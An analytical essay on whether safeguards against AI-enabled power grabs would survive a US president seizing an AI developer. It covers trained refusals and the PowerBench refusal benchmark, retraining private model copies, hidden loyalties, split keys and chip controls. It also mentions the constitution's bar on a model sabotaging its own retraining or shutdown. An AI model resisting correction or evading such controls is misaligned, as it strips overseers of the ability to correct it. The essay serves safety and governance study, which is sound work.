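Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution", published in January 2026, that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Power grabs have historically needed the help of many people, and Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and Claude is meant to refuse even when Anthropic makes the request.

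The constitution does not cover every version of Claude, however. It applies to the general-access models, and Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily have the same training (Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). The limits that mattered in the Pentagon dispute were in a contract. Abiri concludes that even the most principled corporate document cannot restrain a state, and that public institutions have to do it.

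Anthropic lets Claude refuse to take part in something it objects to, but does not want it to sabotage its own retraining or prevent a shutdown. This limit is sensible because developers cannot yet be sure that a model's values are sound, and a model that fought correction could be very dangerous. If the state seized Anthropic, Claude might decide that its new managers had no legitimate authority and stop working for them, but it would not stop them from changing it.

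### How often models refuse to help with power grabs

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. They wrote 576 such requests in English, plus 192 control requests that wouldn't shift power but that a cautious assistant might still refuse, such as a request to explain how a type of scam works. They sent each request once to each of 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Another model graded the answers, counting an answer as a refusal only if it gave no significant help.

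| Type of request | Who gains and who loses | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains and nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Somebody else loses and the user gains nothing | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user gains what somebody else loses | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. They also refused more when more people stood to lose. For power grabs, the average refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models refused requests set in government more often than average and, to a smaller extent, requests from users who already held a strong position.

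These requests are much milder than a self-coup. In one power grab, a recent graduate wants to become the licensing officer of a national research archive, a new post that would take over decisions its contributors now vote on. Seeking that job is legal, and some people would think a model should help. Martorell and colleagues deliberately left out illegal and harmful methods, so their rates do not show how often models would refuse to plan the arrest of legislators. They also tested only the first reply, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning reasoning on made refusals less common.

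Refusal rates across the three kinds of power-shifting request ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% among the 24 models. These differences matter more to an incumbent than the average rates, because someone in power who could choose freely among the models could pick one that almost never refused, without seizing or retraining anything.

### What retraining would cost an incumbent

Whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it, so its trained refusals last only as long as the people in control want them to. These refusals could still be useful if retraining took a long time, cost a lot or attracted attention.

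Computing power is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, because adjusting a finished model takes far less of it than building one. The delay would probably be short too. Forethought notes in its report on coups that technical staff often retrain models as part of their research, and that more work is needed on how to stop anyone from abusing this. If retraining took two weeks, and the incumbent could not use the developer against any check until then, the chance of eventual reversal in the earlier formula's worst case would rise from 39% to 45%. There might be no delay if the developer already had a version without safeguards, which is one reason Forethought suggests that developers avoid training such versions.

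Outsiders could notice changes to a public assistant. PowerBench contains 64 power-grab requests in which a whole society would lose power. If a model refused 26 of them in January and six in March, the drop would be much too large to be chance, and anyone with an account could run the test. But officials could leave the public version alone and retrain a private copy. Only the staff who retrained it, or an auditor with access to it, would know.

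Having to retrain the model may still help those staff recognise what is happening. Searching for one organiser's name can look routine, but an order to make a model stop refusing illegal requests is hard to misunderstand. A careful incumbent would avoid describing the change that way. The Pentagon used the phrase "all lawful uses" when it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

### Remedies that a leader could remove

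Forethought's coup report recommends rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and arrangements that give more people the power to stop a coup. The technical measures include trained refusals, audits for hidden loyalties, strict limits on who can access the model weights, and exercises in which a team tries to stage a coup with the company's own models. The report acknowledges that a leader who wanted power could remove these measures.

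Forethought still expects these safeguards to help. A leader would find it harder to justify removing ones that were already well established and barely slowed anyone's work. Some leaders may also try to seize power only if they have an easy chance.

Forethought has more confidence in remedies that involve other powerful people. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and legislators or companies that would lose information or a veto have a reason to resist. This works when the government buys from a developer, although Anthropic's experience shows that a government can punish a supplier for sticking to its terms. It fails once the government seizes the developer, because the government then controls both sides of the contract.

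Another proposed rule would survive state control better. Forethought wants militaries to build their systems with AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty planted by one developer could not spread through the whole force. A president who had seized one developer would still not control the AI supplied by the others.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of the development of human-level AI. It proposes seven safety features: rapid reporting of dangerous capabilities, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, internal auditors, a division to watch foreign rivals and plan for crises, technology for verifying treaties, and limits on automated research.

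The board would be the strongest check. Congress would give this civilian group of technical experts the power to block the training of large new models and their use inside the project. Each new stage would need a supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board on two nuclear safety bodies whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from one of those bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a president might also dismiss members of an AI board.

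Even a board that kept its members would be of limited use against entrenchment, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge only whether a model is technically safe and leave decisions about strategic use to others. It could properly approve a very reliable model that officials then used to find opposition organisers. She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but that would not stop anyone from using a finished model.

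Hastings-Woodhouse includes a plan for responding to an "internal coup", in which people inside the project try to seize power. The response might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention, but neither would help much if the president were the one seizing power. She says the risks of concentrated power need serious attention but are beyond the scope of her report. The features she describes mainly address accidents, misuse and foreign crises, and she does not discuss whether a president could remove them.

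### Engineers who resign or speak out

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and the staff's threat to leave brought him back. This showed that employees can overrule the people who legally control a company. OpenAI could not have replaced them quickly, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. But they used their power to reinstate a chief executive against the board meant to restrain him, so the episode is weaker evidence that employees would act as a safeguard than that they could.

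Engineers who quit after a seizure would need somewhere else to work. Rivals would probably want to hire them, but the government might press those rivals not to. Many engineers are also foreign citizens whose visas the government controls. And as AI takes over more of the research, engineers' departures will matter less.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers have a strong incentive to automate AI research because researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. It cites Google's use of AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. Writing code is only part of research, so these figures overstate how many people a company could do without.

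Suppose half of a developer's researchers resign. If people do all the research, output might fall by half. If AI does 80% of it and can carry on without them, output falls by only 10%. The loss would be much larger if everything else had to wait for the part that people still did, such as deciding which results to trust. Staff will therefore keep some leverage as long as AI does a necessary step badly.

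Whistleblowing holds up better because it takes only one person. But that person has to know about the abuse, and automation reduces the number of people who do. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, cutting their number from 20 to three lowers the chance of at least one report from 64% to 14%. Stix and colleagues worry that a company that kept its most advanced systems for internal use could accumulate power without outsiders noticing, and a seized developer could do the same.

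Resignations can also hinder whistleblowing. If every engineer who objected left in the first month, the public would learn that something was wrong, but the people who remained might be the least likely to report what happened in the sixth month. Those who stayed would need a safe way to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting employees raise objections anonymously through a representative. If the president ordered the abuse, that representative would need to be able to take the complaint outside the executive branch.

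### Keys that need three of five people

Cryptography can make a model unusable unless several people agree to unlock it. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key among, say, five holders, so that it takes any three of them to rebuild the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7. A curve that equals 7 when x is 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², can encode it. Each of five holders gets one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders together can work out the curve and find the key. Two holders cannot, because many such curves pass through their two points, and those curves have different values when x is 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps two holders from learning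 anything about the key.

The five holders might be the developer, a federal court, a committee of Congress, an allied government and a cloud company. A president who had seized the developer and intimidated the cloud company into complying would still need one more holder.

But a computer needs the unlocked weights to run a model, and anyone who copies them at that point no longer needs the people who hold the split keys. On the day of a seizure, the developer's current models would already be running on thousands of chips. Some chips can keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but researchers with physical access to the machines have broken protections of this kind, and a government that seized the buildings would have that access too. Split keys would best protect a finished model that nobody had unlocked yet, such as one the developer had held back as too dangerous.

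The holders could instead split a signing key. Chips would run only models with a valid digital signature, which at least three holders would have to approve. This would work better if someone copied the model, because retraining the copy would change its weights and the chips would reject it without a new signature. But today's AI chips run any model, so officials could use those.

Forethought proposes the simpler measure of taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and keeping it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and even a small change to them would change it. It would not prevent retraining, but anyone who could check the copy of the model that officials were actually using could detect the change.

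### Rivals and downloaded models

Rival developers can sell judges and reporters tools that the incumbent does not control. Forethought adds that AI systems from different developers could monitor each other in sensitive jobs, if they were about equally capable. But American rivals depend on the government's permission to operate, as the Fable 5 directive showed. Rivals abroad are safer from such orders, though many rely on American-designed chips.

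Nobody can recall a copy of a model, which defeats split keys but helps keep open-weight models available. A newspaper that downloaded a good model before the seizure could keep running it on its own computers, whatever the president ordered, but the model would become outdated unless somebody kept releasing new ones. If a Chinese model refused to help with political work, users could train the refusals out, as an incumbent can with a seized model.

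Sharing every AI capability widely would create other dangers. Forethought wants most of them shared because sole access makes a coup easier, but it would leave weapons research to several government bodies that monitor one another. It would give the most powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. Companies and governments would still have to choose those people, and an incumbent could try to influence the choice.

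### Allies and chip suppliers

Forethought suggests spreading decisions about AI among countries, and cites as a model the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb without each other's consent. But the agreement did not last. Roosevelt and Churchill had made it in secret, and most members of Congress did not know it existed when they passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. A public treaty would be harder to ignore, but allies would still have to care enough about Americans' political rights to risk a quarrel with the US government.

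Allies do have one strong source of leverage, which is the supply of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. It uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory that the chips need. These companies and their governments could stop supplying a seized developer, and a US president could not dismiss any of them.

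This would work slowly, because the chips already in the developer's data centres would keep running for years. If the developer received no new chips while its rivals doubled their computing power every year, it would have half as much as they did after one year and a quarter after two. That would make it hard to train the best models, but officials could still search stored conversations just as easily. A president could also take chips from other American companies. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, so it would have a very strong reason to keep delivering chips.

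Foreign suppliers could act much faster if chips needed regular permission to operate. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. She proposes it mainly to enforce treaties, and cites estimates that it would take several years to develop and deploy. Whether it could restrain an incumbent would depend on who issued the licences. She wants the US government to pay Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, to help develop the technology. If Washington also controlled the licences, the president could use them to switch off everyone else's chips. Bostrom's proposal would give control to several countries, which could then switch off the president's chips.

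This table applies the test to a US president who has seized one developer.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals, including law-following AI | The people who hold the weights leaving them in place | Only until retraining |
| Contract terms | A seller the government does not control | Not at the seized developer |
| Audits and fingerprints | Access to the copy that officials really use | Only while officials allow it |
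| A board created by Congress | Members the president cannot dismiss, and staff who obey them | Doubtful |
| Resignation | Work that AI cannot do, and other employers | At first, but less as AI does more research |
| Whistleblowing | One person who knows, and a safe place to report | Probably, though fewer people may know |
| Split keys | Nobody copying the unlocked weights | Only for models still locked |
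| Rival developers | Permission to operate, and chips | Partly, and better abroad |
| Downloaded open-weight models | Computers to run them | Yes, but they become outdated |
| Allied governments | Willingness to risk a quarrel with Washington | Yes, but they may not act |
| Foreign chip suppliers | The same willingness, and the developer's need for new chips | Yes, but they act slowly |
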